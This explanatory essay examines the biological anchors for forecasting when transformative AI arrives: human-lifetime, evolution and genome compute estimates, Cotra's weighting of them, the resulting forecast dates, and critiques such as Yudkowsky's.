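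The size of the data gap also depends on what one counts. People hear and read far fewer words than a language model is trained on, but their senses deliver much more than words. By a common estimate, the eyes alone send the brain about 10^7 bits a second, or 10^16 bits over a lifetime, while GPT-3's training text is roughly 10^13 bits. Much of what the eyes send is repetitive, so this doesn't prove that people have more to learn from, but it does make it hard to say whether they need less data or just get a different kind. The lifetime total of 10^24 FLOP is the same either way.

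### Byrnes's analogy between the genome and code

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes proposes that a training run should be compared with a person's lifetime of learning. He compares the genome to the code that engineers write, and evolution to their work in designing it.

The code for training a language model specifies how the network's parts connect, how its parameters are adjusted and what counts as an error. It contains almost none of the information the finished model holds. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, so it too can only contain instructions for growing a brain that learns. A native Mandarin speaker learned the language from other people in childhood, and none of its vocabulary is in their DNA.

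Engineers sometimes work a little like evolution, running the same training program many times with different settings and keeping whichever version works best. Byrnes accepts this but doesn't think it justifies the comparison with evolution, because people still design most of the learning algorithm and can understand how it works, and the search only adjusts their design.

His analogy supports the third premise of the lifetime argument, that a person's learning is the counterpart of a training run, but not the fourth, that engineers can build systems that learn as efficiently. Each adult learned their abilities with about one lifetime of brain computation, but started from a genome that evolution had been improving for hundreds of millions of years. To train a comparable system with 10^24 FLOP, engineers would need code about as good as the part of the genome that builds the brain.

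So even if the analogy holds, it gives an estimate of training compute but not a date for human-equivalent systems. If the right code needs only 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP of training, enough computing power has been affordable since about 2020, and the date depends on when researchers find that code. The brain's FLOP/s doesn't help estimate how long that will take.

The lifetime anchor also counts only one brain, although reaching a high level of skill may take more than one. To produce a world champion at Go, a country has to teach the game to a huge number of children, nearly all of whom will fall short. If it takes 10,000 serious students to produce one champion, their brains perform up to 10^28 FLOP while they grow up, though most of that goes towards abilities unrelated to Go. Counting the other learners hardly matters for ordinary jobs, which most people can learn, but it could add several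 orders of magnitude to the estimate for a system meant to match the best scientists.

### Training runs larger than a lifetime

Since 2022, companies have trained models with far more than 10^24 FLOP, so forecasters can now look at what such runs produce instead of inferring it from the fact that nobody had tried one. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, which reportedly finished training by August 2022. Epoch AI also estimates 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 3 and about 5 × 10^26 for its Grok 4, both released in 2025.

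| Model | Estimated training FLOP | Lifetimes at 10^24 FLOP each |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar (2019) | 10^23 | 0.1 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | 0.3 |
| Llama-2 70B (2023) | 8.4 × 10^23 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |

Companies rarely publish these totals, and MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that most figures for the largest recent runs are informal estimates. They estimate that the compute used in the largest runs grows by a factor of about 4.5 a year. If that pace has continued since Grok 4, the largest run in late 2026 would be around 3 × 10^27 FLOP, or 3,000 lifetimes, but this is an extrapolation.

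GPT-4 did not match an adult at every cognitive task, even though its training used well over the lifetime estimate of compute, so the lifetime argument does not hold without adjustment. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that the best models of early 2023 had more general knowledge than any living person but did little better than random guessing on science questions that required careful reasoning. The argument still fails with a larger brain estimate. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's main range, a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 3 used more than four times that.

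The false premise is that engineers' methods learn as efficiently as people do. A better learning algorithm might need far less compute than current ones, so the training runs don't show that 10^24 FLOP is too little for any possible method. The comparison with a human childhood is also inexact, because a person learns a language or two and one profession, while GPT-4 learned something about nearly every subject people write about. A developer who wanted only one person's range of knowledge might need less compute, though nobody has shown that narrower training would produce a person's reasoning ability.

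The adjusted anchor is harder to test. In raw FLOP, Grok 4 used half of Cotra's first median of 10^27 and a twentieth of her final median of 10^28. But her estimates assume 2020 algorithms, and better algorithms get more out of each FLOP. Forecasters account for this with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate this gain at about a factor of 3 each year. Over the five years from 2020 to Grok 4, it compounds to a factor of about 240, which makes Grok 4's effective compute roughly 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, twelve times Cotra's final median.

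Half of the anchor's remaining probability lay below that median. Grok 4 didn't transform the economy, so on this calculation the anchor has lost more than half of the probability it had left in 2020. It hasn't been ruled out, because its long tail reaches well past 10^29. The factor of 3 is also an average for reaching a fixed level of performance with language models, and progress on the abilities they still lack could be slower. If so, Grok 4's effective compute was lower for those abilities, which makes it a weaker test of the anchor.

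Cotra described two ways the lifetime anchor could be right. In the first, a model uses as much compute per second as the brain but learns from much less data than current trends suggest. In the second, which she found more plausible, a small model runs on 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP per subjective second, has about as many parameters, and gets a useful training signal every 1 to 10 seconds. With the constants from her video game example, her formula gives a training compute of 10^23 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP for the small model.

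Cotra still thought the small model quite unlikely to be enough, because it would have to be far more efficient than a brain. Yet it closely resembles the language models companies have built since. A model with 50 billion active parameters runs on 10^12 FLOP/s at 10 tokens per second, and most of its training signals come from single tokens. If models of roughly this size become transformative, they will have done so in a way that Cotra described but gave little weight. Their training may also take much more compute than her formula suggests, as it did for gpt-oss-120b.

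### The estimate of a 100,000-fold gap

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that language models learn "very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than humans", meaning that a model needs 100,000 times as much computation as a brain performs by adulthood. They write in the present tense, but the number is for a hypothetical successor to GPT-4, which they called GPT-6 before OpenAI gave that name to a real model. They assume that growth in training compute would allow this model to be trained with 10^29 FLOP and that it would be as capable as a person. Dividing 10^29 by Cotra's 10^24 gives 100,000.

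The result depends on the guess that human-level ability arrives at 10^29 FLOP. If it arrives at 10^27 instead, the gap is a factor of 1,000. Uncertainty about the brain's FLOP/s could make the gap 100 times larger or smaller. The estimate is close to the 300,000-fold gap between the lifetime and scaling-law totals, but the agreement may be a coincidence, because the estimate rests on a trend in company spending and the 300,000-fold figure on a rule for choosing the amount of data.

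MacAskill and Moorhouse use the figure to judge how much better learning algorithms could become. If a brain can learn with 10^24 FLOP, engineers with a model trained on 10^29 FLOP might eventually reach the same ability with 100,000 times less compute. AI systems that do research could speed this up by improving the algorithms used to train their successors. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the limit is probably well beyond the brain's efficiency, since computers can use methods that biology can't, but they accept that progress could stall long before then.

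A gap of this size matters less once a developer has trained the first system, because the developer can then copy it. Every new human worker has to grow up and learn separately, which takes about 10^24 FLOP of brain computation. If a company uses 10^29 FLOP to train a system and runs 100,000 copies of it, the training compute per copy falls to about the same amount.

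## Evolution counted as the training run, and what it passes on

The lifetime total of 10^24 FLOP leaves out the computation involved in evolving brains that learn so well. Evolution produced the human genome by selecting among an enormous number of animals, each with a nervous system that performed some computation. If engineers had to repeat that work to get an equally good learner, the training compute would be the total computation performed by all those nervous systems. Cotra calls this the evolution anchor.

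### Cotra's calculation

training FLOP ≈ 10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

The first factor is the time since the first neurons. Nearly all animals have neurons, so nervous systems probably date from when animals split off from other complex life. That was about 600 million years ago, or 2 × 10^16 seconds, which Cotra rounds to 10^16. The other two factors describe the average ancestor, and for these she uses a nematode, a tiny worm. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes are alive at any time. One species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, and she assumes 10^4 FLOP/s per worm.

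She uses the human brain's FLOP/s in this calculation only for comparison: 7 billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP every second, close to the nematodes' 10^25. But people have existed for only a tiny part of evolutionary history, and Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, put the human population before farming at under 10 million. Ten million people over 300,000 years add about 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of the total. If the brain estimate were 100 times higher, they would still add only a ten-thousandth.

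Unlike the scaling-law and lifetime methods, the evolution anchor doesn't convert the brain's rate into a training total. It is a separate estimate, but it shares an assumption with Carlsmith's about how much compute a synapse needs. It allows 10^4 FLOP/s for 7,500 synapses, or roughly 1 FLOP/s per synapse, and his central figure for the human brain implies 1 to 10. If modelling a synapse takes far more than that, both estimates are too low.

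For the evolution anchor, Cotra uses a wide probability distribution centred on 10^41 FLOP, with a long tail towards lower values. She gives the anchor a weight of 10%, and assigns another 10% to the possibility that even this much compute would not be enough with 2020 methods. She is therefore about 90% confident that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough, which is why some forecasters treat the anchor as a rough upper limit.

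### Counting neurons or energy instead

Shulman and Bostrom made a similar estimate from insects eight years before Cotra. They start with 10^19 insects, give each the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiply by ten to cover all other animals, for a total of 10^25 neurons. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, so simulating all these neurons for a billion years would take 3 × 10^44 FLOP, about 3,000 times Cotra's total. More abstract models could use as little as 1 FLOP/s per neuron and the most detailed ones about 10^10, so the estimates range from 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP.

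They express the result as a rate, the FLOP/s a computer would need to rerun the whole history in one year. They give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, though the inputs they list give 10^34 at the lower end. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10^16 FLOP/s.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, starts from energy. Physics sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing one bit of information, called the Landauer limit, which falls with temperature. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, describe his steps. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, which at the temperature of deep space could pay for 10^47 erasures. He then divides by:

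- 100 to 1,000, because each FLOP probably takes that many erasures
- 10,000 to 100,000, because real systems work far above the limit
- 100 to 1,000, because most of the energy did nothing for evolution
- 100, because the Earth's surface is about 100 times as warm as deep space.

That leaves about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten this bound. They reason that a human turns energy into computation more efficiently than the Earth does, since most sunlight powers no information processing. Applying a human's efficiency to the Earth's energy should therefore overstate what evolution computed. This gives an upper bound of 2 × 10^40 FLOP if efficiency is based on the whole body's food energy, and 6 × 10^40 if it is based on only the brain's. Their best guesses are much lower, at about 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37.

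Ahuja and Schmidt's bounds don't follow from the method they describe. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, 4 × 10^24 joules a year for a billion years gives 2 × 10^47 FLOP, about 3 million times their figure. Erdil's allowance for energy that did nothing for evolution would lower this only to between 2 × 10^44 and 2 × 10^45. The spreadsheet behind their bounds must use a further reduction or contain a mistake. Ahuja and Schmidt published the work as a draft and warned that they might not have checked every fact, so it is a poor reason to lower Cotra's 10^41.

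| Estimate | What it counts | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt | Earth's energy at a body's efficiency | 2 × 10^40 (upper bound) |
| Ahuja and Schmidt | Earth's energy at a brain's efficiency | 6 × 10^40 (upper bound) |
| Cotra | Nervous systems, with a nematode as the average ancestor | 10^41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom | 10^25 neurons at 1,000 FLOP/s each | 3 × 10^44 |
| Erdil | Earth's energy, with reductions for waste | 10^45 |

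### The cost of the environment

Animals evolved in a world where nobody had to compute the weather, food or predators. Someone who reran evolution on a computer would have to simulate some version of that world. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, argues that Cotra's total may be too low because it leaves out this computation. The omission matters most to people who use 10^41 FLOP as an upper limit.

Ahuja and Schmidt calculate the total FLOP for two of his examples. The hardware recommended for the video game Minecraft performs up to 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, so running it for 10^16 seconds takes 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Simulating the atmosphere on a supercomputer for the same time takes 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Either would add a negligible amount to 10^41 FLOP.

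But a single game of Minecraft couldn't hold 10^21 worms. If each worm needed its own copy, the environment would take 5 × 10^48 FLOP, or 50 million times as much as the nervous systems. Animals share a world, so the real requirement is presumably somewhere between one game in total and one per worm. Suppose a developer uses as much compute for the environment as for the nervous systems, doubling the total. Spread over the Earth's surface, that allows 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s for every 10 m × 10 m square, four times the Minecraft figure. This might be enough for fairly detailed physics, though about 200 million worms would have to share each square.

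The hard part is deciding how much detail a simulated world needs. The blogger Meandering Moose assumes that it has to include every atom, because evolution works by changing molecules of DNA. He multiplies 10^10 people by 10^28 atoms each, adds a factor of a million for all other life and the environment, and allows 1 FLOP per atom per second, for a total of 10^60. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that the factor of a million is arbitrary and that 1 FLOP is far too little to simulate an atom. They spent about 15 hours looking for the least detailed world that could still produce intelligence, and gave up. They also noticed that a smaller, simpler world would give only a guess about what might have been enough, not an estimate of what evolution did.

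Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for producing intelligence is the one most like nature. An artificial world could reward abstract reasoning directly, and a short test might measure a creature's ability using much less computation than simulating its whole life. This seems right for an engineer who knows what to test for. It also means the environment could require almost no computation, as it does for a language model, whose training text only has to be stored and read.

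### How engineers could use less

The number of worms alive depends on how much food and space they have, and Cotra thinks it was probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Simulating a smaller population could reduce the compute needed, but fewer mutations would be tried in each generation, so cutting the population by a factor of a million wouldn't necessarily cut total compute by the same factor.

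Engineers can also choose what to select for. In nature, a flood may kill a clever animal while duller ones leave many descendants. Shulman and Bostrom add that intelligence has drawbacks, such as higher energy use and a longer childhood, which can outweigh its benefits in a dangerous environment. Much selection went into traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune systems that keep up with parasites. Mutations that had already killed many carriers also kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding these inefficiencies could save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude of computation, and find no good way to narrow the range.

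Gradient descent may save the most compute relative to evolution, because it can improve billions of parameters together after each backward pass. Natural selection depends only on the number of surviving offspring, which gives very little information about which of an animal's genes helped. For this reason, Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, would cut the evolution anchor's weight from 10% to 3%.

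Cotra agrees that engineers could probably do better than evolution but leaves the centre at 10^41. She may have underestimated the true total, for example by ignoring the cells that came before neurons. Lowering the anchor by more than a factor of 1,000 would also put it below her long-horizon anchor of 10^38, which already assumes gradient descent. Keeping the anchors distinct in this way is reasonable, but it makes 10^41 a deliberately cautious number.

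Existing systems suggest that training can take far less computation than evolution did. At 10^25 FLOP/s, all the nervous systems in Cotra's calculation perform as much computation in 50 seconds as xAI used to train Grok 4, if the estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is right. They match AlphaStar's training in a hundredth of a second. If training were as inefficient as natural selection, these systems could do no more than the very first animals with neurons, but AlphaStar can play StarCraft and Grok 4 can write code. The comparison is weaker evidence about abilities that current systems lack, such as mastering a new field over months as efficiently as a person. Cotra thought something like evolution might be necessary for those abilities.

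### Whether evolution was lucky

Treating 10^41 as enough also assumes that a second run of evolution would probably succeed. Shulman and Bostrom explain why the evolution of human intelligence on Earth is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Any intelligent beings who ask the question will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, whether it evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000. This is an observation selection effect, because planets where intelligence never evolves have no one to observe the failure.

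If the unlucky case were true, rerunning evolution would take about 10^1000 attempts. The expected training compute would be 10^1041 FLOP, so the anchor would be useless as an upper limit.

How much to worry depends on an unsettled problem in probability, which a coin toss can illustrate. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You wake up in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads but only 1% are after tails, so heads is 100 times as likely. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence that many people exist. This favours tails by a factor of 100, which cancels the first factor and makes the two outcomes equally likely.

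The self-indication assumption nearly removes the worry when applied to planets. If intelligence evolves easily, there are vastly more observers like us, so our existence is strong evidence that it does. Shulman and Bostrom say that someone who accepts this reasoning should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't extremely hard to evolve, even if the other evidence pointed strongly the other way. Many people will find it suspicious to learn so much about biology from the mere fact that we exist. The assumption also has the strange result that anyone who gives even the smallest chance to an infinite world full of observers like us would have to become certain of it.

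Under the self-sampling assumption, we can't use our own ancestry to judge how hard intelligence was to evolve, but we can use other branches of the family tree, because we would exist whether or not octopuses were clever. Our last common ancestor with the octopus was a worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, and elephants, whose line split about 100 million years ago, also became impressively intelligent. So evolution can get from a simple worm to tool use without extraordinary luck, at least on Earth.

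The evidence from these animals has two gaps. They all inherited neurons from that common ancestor, and nervous systems of this kind may have arisen only once, so evolving neurons could be the improbable step. And no other species has reached human-level intelligence, so that last step could be the improbable one, especially if the brains of crows and octopuses work in ways that natural selection couldn't have extended much further. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence rules out many, but not all, of the ways evolving intelligence could be extremely hard.

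Ahuja and Schmidt report Erdil's attempt to estimate the correction. He uses a model by Robin Hanson, in which intelligent life must pass through several very unlikely steps, and gets an increase of up to six orders of magnitude, which would raise Cotra's total to 10^47. The model spaces these steps about evenly through a planet's history, so the last should have come roughly 300 million years ago. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence are all from the last 10 million years, as Erdil argues, the correction disappears. The adjustment ranges from nothing to a factor of a million depending on one disputed model, so it isn't much use for setting a number, though it is a good reason not to treat 10^41 as a firm ceiling.

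### What fits into a genome

The results of all that selection had to fit in the human genome, which holds 750 megabytes. It has about 3 billion base pairs, and each holds two bits because it can take one of four values. *On the Existence of Information Bottlenecks in Living and Non-Living Systems* (2023) compares this capacity with a brain that has 86 billion neurons and about 7,000 synapses per neuron, or 6 × 10^14 synapses in all.

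It takes 36 bits to pick out one neuron among 86 billion. A list of which neuron each synapse leads to would therefore fill about 2,700 terabytes, over 3 million times the size of the genome. Even with only 10^14 synapses, the list would be 600,000 times the size of the genome. Neither figure includes the strengths of the connections. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) similarly puts the gap at six orders of magnitude or more. The genome also has to specify the rest of the body.

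The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. The genome can't list all the brain's connections, so it must encode rules for growing them. A rule such as "connect each neuron to its nearest neighbours of this type" takes little space and can specify millions of connections.

Rules like this can pass on behaviour as well as an ability to learn. Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning* that most animal behaviour comes from wiring present at birth. A colt can walk within hours and a spider can hunt as soon as it hatches, long before either could have learned much. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs its own species' burrow. Natural selection favours innate behaviour because an animal that functions well from birth is more likely to survive its first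 month and can breed sooner. Learning is useful when the world changes too quickly for genes to adapt. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local trees are.

Inherited structure and learning often work together. Rats have brain cells that each respond to a particular place. A pup inherits the tendency for cells to respond this way, which appears the first time it explores open ground, but it has to learn the map.

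Nobody knows how much compute an engineer would need to replace this inheritance. The genome's size limits how much information it contains, but even a short program can take a very long time to find.

### The genome anchor

Cotra's genome anchor gives the model one parameter for each byte of the genome, or 7.5 × 10^8 parameters. It takes the compute needed to run the model, 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, from her neural network anchors. The idea is that evolution searched among small genomes that grow into large brains, and that researchers might be able to search in the same way. The model has to learn something that evolution selected over whole lifetimes, so she uses a horizon of 1 to 32 subjective years, about 5 years on average.

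With these inputs, her median is 3 × 10^33 FLOP. That is about 30,000 times less than the long-horizon anchor's 10^38, almost entirely because there are so few parameters to train. The constants from her video game example give too high a figure here, about 4 × 10^34, as they did for the short-horizon anchor.

This formula uses the brain estimate only once, in the running cost, so a tenfold error in the brain estimate causes only a tenfold error in the training estimate.

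Cotra doubts that researchers could build such a system soon. It would use about 13 million FLOP per parameter per second, compared with about 30 in her neural network anchors. To get so much computation out of so few parameters, researchers would have to write a lot of structure into the program, which requires knowing much more about how intelligence works. If this were easy, she argues, developers would already have done it to save money on training. And nobody knows whether gradient descent could find good values for parameters that each affect so much of the network.

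She finds a second reading more plausible, in which a developer trains an ordinary large network mostly on short tasks and the size of the genome indicates how many long examples it also needs. But one of her own tests counts against both readings. A mouse's genome is nearly the same size as a person's. If genome size determined the compute needed for learning to learn, training a small network to pick up new video games as fast as a person would have taken about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or $2.25 million in 2020. Many laboratories could have afforded that, but none had succeeded despite various attempts. She gave the anchor a weight of 10%.

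Mice and people have about the same amount of DNA but are very different, so the number of bytes in a genome isn't a good measure of how hard a brain's design was to find.

Researchers have since built small systems of roughly this kind. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes one design in which a small "genomic" network generates the connection strengths of a much larger one. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* uses two nested training loops, an outer one that improves the genome and an inner one in which the resulting network learns. The small genome forces the system to find simple circuits that it can reuse. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) tested networks grown this way on two kinds of task, including working out whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. The grown networks performed as well as networks with directly trained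 connections and had far more compressible connections.

These results resolve part of Cotra's third doubt, since training did find good values for a genome-like set of parameters. They are weak evidence about her first doubt, because a short rule can capture the very regular structure of checking for odd and even numbers. Nobody has shown that a few hundred million parameters can generate a network that writes and reasons as well as today's language models.

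### Evolution, childhood or neither

We have to decide what a real training run corresponds to in biology before we can compare it with any of these totals. People in the field disagree about whether pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, is more like evolution or more like growing up.

The case for treating childhood as the training run rests mainly on what the model learns. Pretraining gives a network vocabulary, facts and habits of style, all of which a person picks up after birth. Byrnes's comparison of the genome to the training code fits this view. The genome also seems too small to be the counterpart of a trained model's parameters. Those of Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, nearly 200 times as much as the human genome. The comparison with childhood is weakest at the start, because a newborn's brain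 already has a great deal of useful structure, while a new network's parameters are random numbers.

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, puts more weight on that starting point. In the October 2025 podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him why AI shouldn't learn from scratch as animals do. Karpathy replied that animals don't, since a zebra runs after its mother minutes after birth and can't have learned that by trial and error. He calls pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point from which other kinds of learning can work.

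His best evidence is a project he worked on at OpenAI, in which a program was trained to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It pressed keys more or less at random, so it almost never earned a reward it could learn from. Developers now start from a language model when they train this kind of program, and it works much better. Pretraining gives the program a useful starting point for learning, as evolution does for the zebra.

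Patel objected that evolution passes on a method for acquiring knowledge rather than knowledge itself, because the genome has no room for more, while pretraining passes on an enormous amount of knowledge. (He gives the genome's size as three gigabytes, which counts one byte per base pair.) Karpathy accepted much of this. He answered that pretraining both stores facts and builds circuits for solving problems and for learning from the text the model is currently reading, and that only the circuit-building is like evolution. He suspects that the stored facts may even get in the way, and would like to remove many of them and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

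A model's ability to learn from the current text is the strongest point in favour of comparing training with evolution. Training produced that ability, much as evolution produced the ability to learn in childhood. Patel compared learning in training with learning from a prompt, using figures for Llama 3 70B. The model trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its parameters hold about 0.07 bits per training token. While it reads a prompt, it stores about 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares what a model retains from training to a hazy memory of something you read a year ago, and what it stores from the prompt to what you have in mind right now. The comparison with childhood is limited, though, because the model loses what it learned from the prompt when the conversation ends, while a child keeps much of what it learns.

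Karpathy gives a third answer. He says developers are building "ghosts" rather than animals, because the models learn by imitating what people have put on the internet. I think this is the most useful of the three for estimating compute.

The training text already contains the results of evolution, childhood and thousands of years of culture, so a developer who trains on it doesn't have to repeat the computation that produced them. Grok 4's estimated training compute was 500 times the lifetime total and one 200-trillionth of the evolution total, but neither ratio measures how close the model is to a person.

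This saving applies only to what people have written about. Karpathy said that the agents of 2025 were weak at tasks unlike anything on the internet. If people have never written down how they do something, a developer has to find another way to train a model to do it, and may have to run more of the trial and error that evolution or a childhood would otherwise have supplied.

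## How the choice of bridge moves forecast dates

Scaling laws, a human lifetime and evolution are bridges from biology to a training total, and the totals range from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP. To get a date from them, a forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each one and estimate how fast developers' computing power will grow. Cotra did both in 2020, and several later forecasters adjusted her model instead of building their own.

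### How Cotra weighted the anchors

She started with the anchors that require the most compute and estimated the probability that each amount, or less, would be enough with 2020 methods. She gave 90% for the evolution anchor and 80% for the long-horizon anchor. She treated the long-horizon anchor as the cautious default because it assumes a network built like existing ones, somewhat larger than a brain, with no shortcut for learning long tasks. She assigned 35% in total to the three anchors that require the least compute and 30% to the medium-horizon anchor, which left 15% of the 80% for the long-horizon anchor.

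| Anchor | Weight | Median training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 |
| Short horizon | 20% | 10^31 |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10^38 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 |
| None of these is enough | 10% | no estimate |

Epoch AI's visual summary has the short and long weights the other way round, at 15% and 20%.

Cotra then mixed the six distributions. To draw a value from the mixture, you pick an anchor at random according to the weights and then draw from that anchor's distribution, which spans several orders of magnitude. For the remaining 10%, she assumed nobody would develop transformative AI this century.

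She admits that the weights depend on intuitions that differ from person to person. She gave an 80% chance that the compute in the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough, but she could see how someone might put that chance at only one in three. That person's median requirement would be above the long-horizon anchor, and the forecast date would be decades later.

### From a FLOP requirement to a year

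In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky estimates that training a model ten times the size of a brain on tasks that take days to months would cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than the world's total wealth. (Karnofsky was then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, which published Cotra's report.) Such a run becomes affordable only if companies spend more, computation gets cheaper and better algorithms reduce the computation needed. Cotra forecast each of these trends separately.

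The medium-horizon anchor illustrates her method. AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP cost about $1 million, so a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020. She assumes that the price halves every 2.5 years, which gives 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2025. She also assumes that the largest training run in 2025 costs $1 billion, so it uses 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The anchor's median is 75 million times as large as that run.

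After 2025, she assumes spending doubles every two years. For this anchor, better algorithms also halve the requirement every two years. Each year, spending contributes a factor of 1.41, prices 1.32 and algorithms 1.41, which multiply to about 2.6. At that rate, the gap closes in 19 years, in 2044.

In her model these trends eventually slow down. Spending can't exceed 1% of the largest country's GDP, a limit she based on projects such as the Manhattan Project. The price of compute levels off after falling by about six orders of magnitude, and better algorithms can reduce the compute required by only two to five orders, depending on the anchor. Because of this slowdown, the anchors that require the most compute give much later dates than they would under constant growth. The evolution anchor's median of 10^41 FLOP falls to 10^36 at best, and a company could afford that only late in the century.

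Repeating the calculation for the whole mixture gives the probability that a sufficient training run will be affordable by each year. It reaches 10% in 2031, 50% in 2052 and about 78% in 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

These dates are estimates of when a developer could afford the computation. Karnofsky points out that a developer also has to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way for the system to attempt the important tasks a huge number of times, which could prove prohibitively difficult.

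### What the gaps are worth in years

If effective compute grows by a constant factor g each year, a gap of n orders of magnitude takes this long to close:

years = n / log10(g)

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, gives two values for g, the yearly growth: 3.6, which Cotra's model predicted, and 10.7, which more recent data show. The table uses each value to calculate how long it would take to get from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020 to each total. The calculation is only arithmetic, since it assumes constant growth and ignores every limit on spending, prices and algorithms.

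| Bridge | Training FLOP | Years after GPT-3 at 3.6 times a year | Years after GPT-3 at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lifetime, unadjusted | 10^24 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lifetime anchor, as Cotra used it | 10^28 | 8 | 4 |
| 20 tokens per parameter, from 10^15 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^29 | 11 | 6 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 14 | 7 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 20 | 11 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 26 | 14 |
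| Evolution | 10^41 | 31 | 17 |

The unadjusted lifetime total and the evolution total are 17 orders of magnitude apart. That gap would take about 31 years to close at the slower rate and 17 at the faster one. Cotra set the lifetime anchor at 10^28, which narrows the gap to 13 orders, or 23 and 13 years. The slower rate, a factor of 3.6 a year, is also higher than she assumes after 2025, when the yearly factor for the anchors that require more compute is about 2.6. At 2.6, closing 17 orders would take about 40 years even without the limits.

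Errors in the brain estimate move forecast dates much less than the choice of bridge does, so an exact figure for the brain's FLOP/s would leave most of the disagreement about dates unresolved. Suppose the true figure is 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's main range, instead of 10^15. The lifetime total rises 100-fold, which delays the date by less than four years at the slower rate. The scaling-law total depends on the square of the brain's rate, so it rises 10,000-fold and the delay is about seven years. The evolution total doesn't change.

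Faster growth shrinks all of these differences, as Kurzweil noted about errors in the brain figure. It also makes the bridges with lower compute totals easier to test. At 10.7 times a year, developers passed the first three totals in the table by about the middle of 2026 and would reach the short-horizon median around the end of 2027.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argues that the amount of computation a brain or evolution used is specific to that process. Engineers search for designs differently, and their methods keep changing, so a biological total doesn't determine how much computation they will need. *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 account of the dispute on Astral Codex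 Ten, contrasts scientists working things out in a laboratory with nematodes eating one another, to illustrate the argument that the computation used by one design method gives no useful estimate of what the other needs.

Much of the essay is a dialogue in which an imagined Open Philanthropy replies that its model already covers this, because it assumes better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two or three years, and readers can change that number if they disagree. Yudkowsky responds with a challenge to play Go at a professional level using only the methods of 2006 and 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a top professional in 2016. A factor of 8 to 16 is three or four halvings, about what the formula allows for a decade. But in 2006 researchers were only starting to publish ways of training networks with many layers, and nobody knew how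 to build such a program with anywhere near that amount of compute. Some discoveries make a task possible for the first time, and a steady yearly reduction in the compute requirement describes them poorly.

He also concluded from this that AI should arrive earlier than Cotra's median, either because existing methods would work sooner than she expected or because new ones would replace them. If existing methods would not produce AI until the 2050s, he argued, researchers would probably find better ones before then. He gave few numbers, but he had offered, not entirely seriously, even odds on 2030 to the economist Bryan Caplan.

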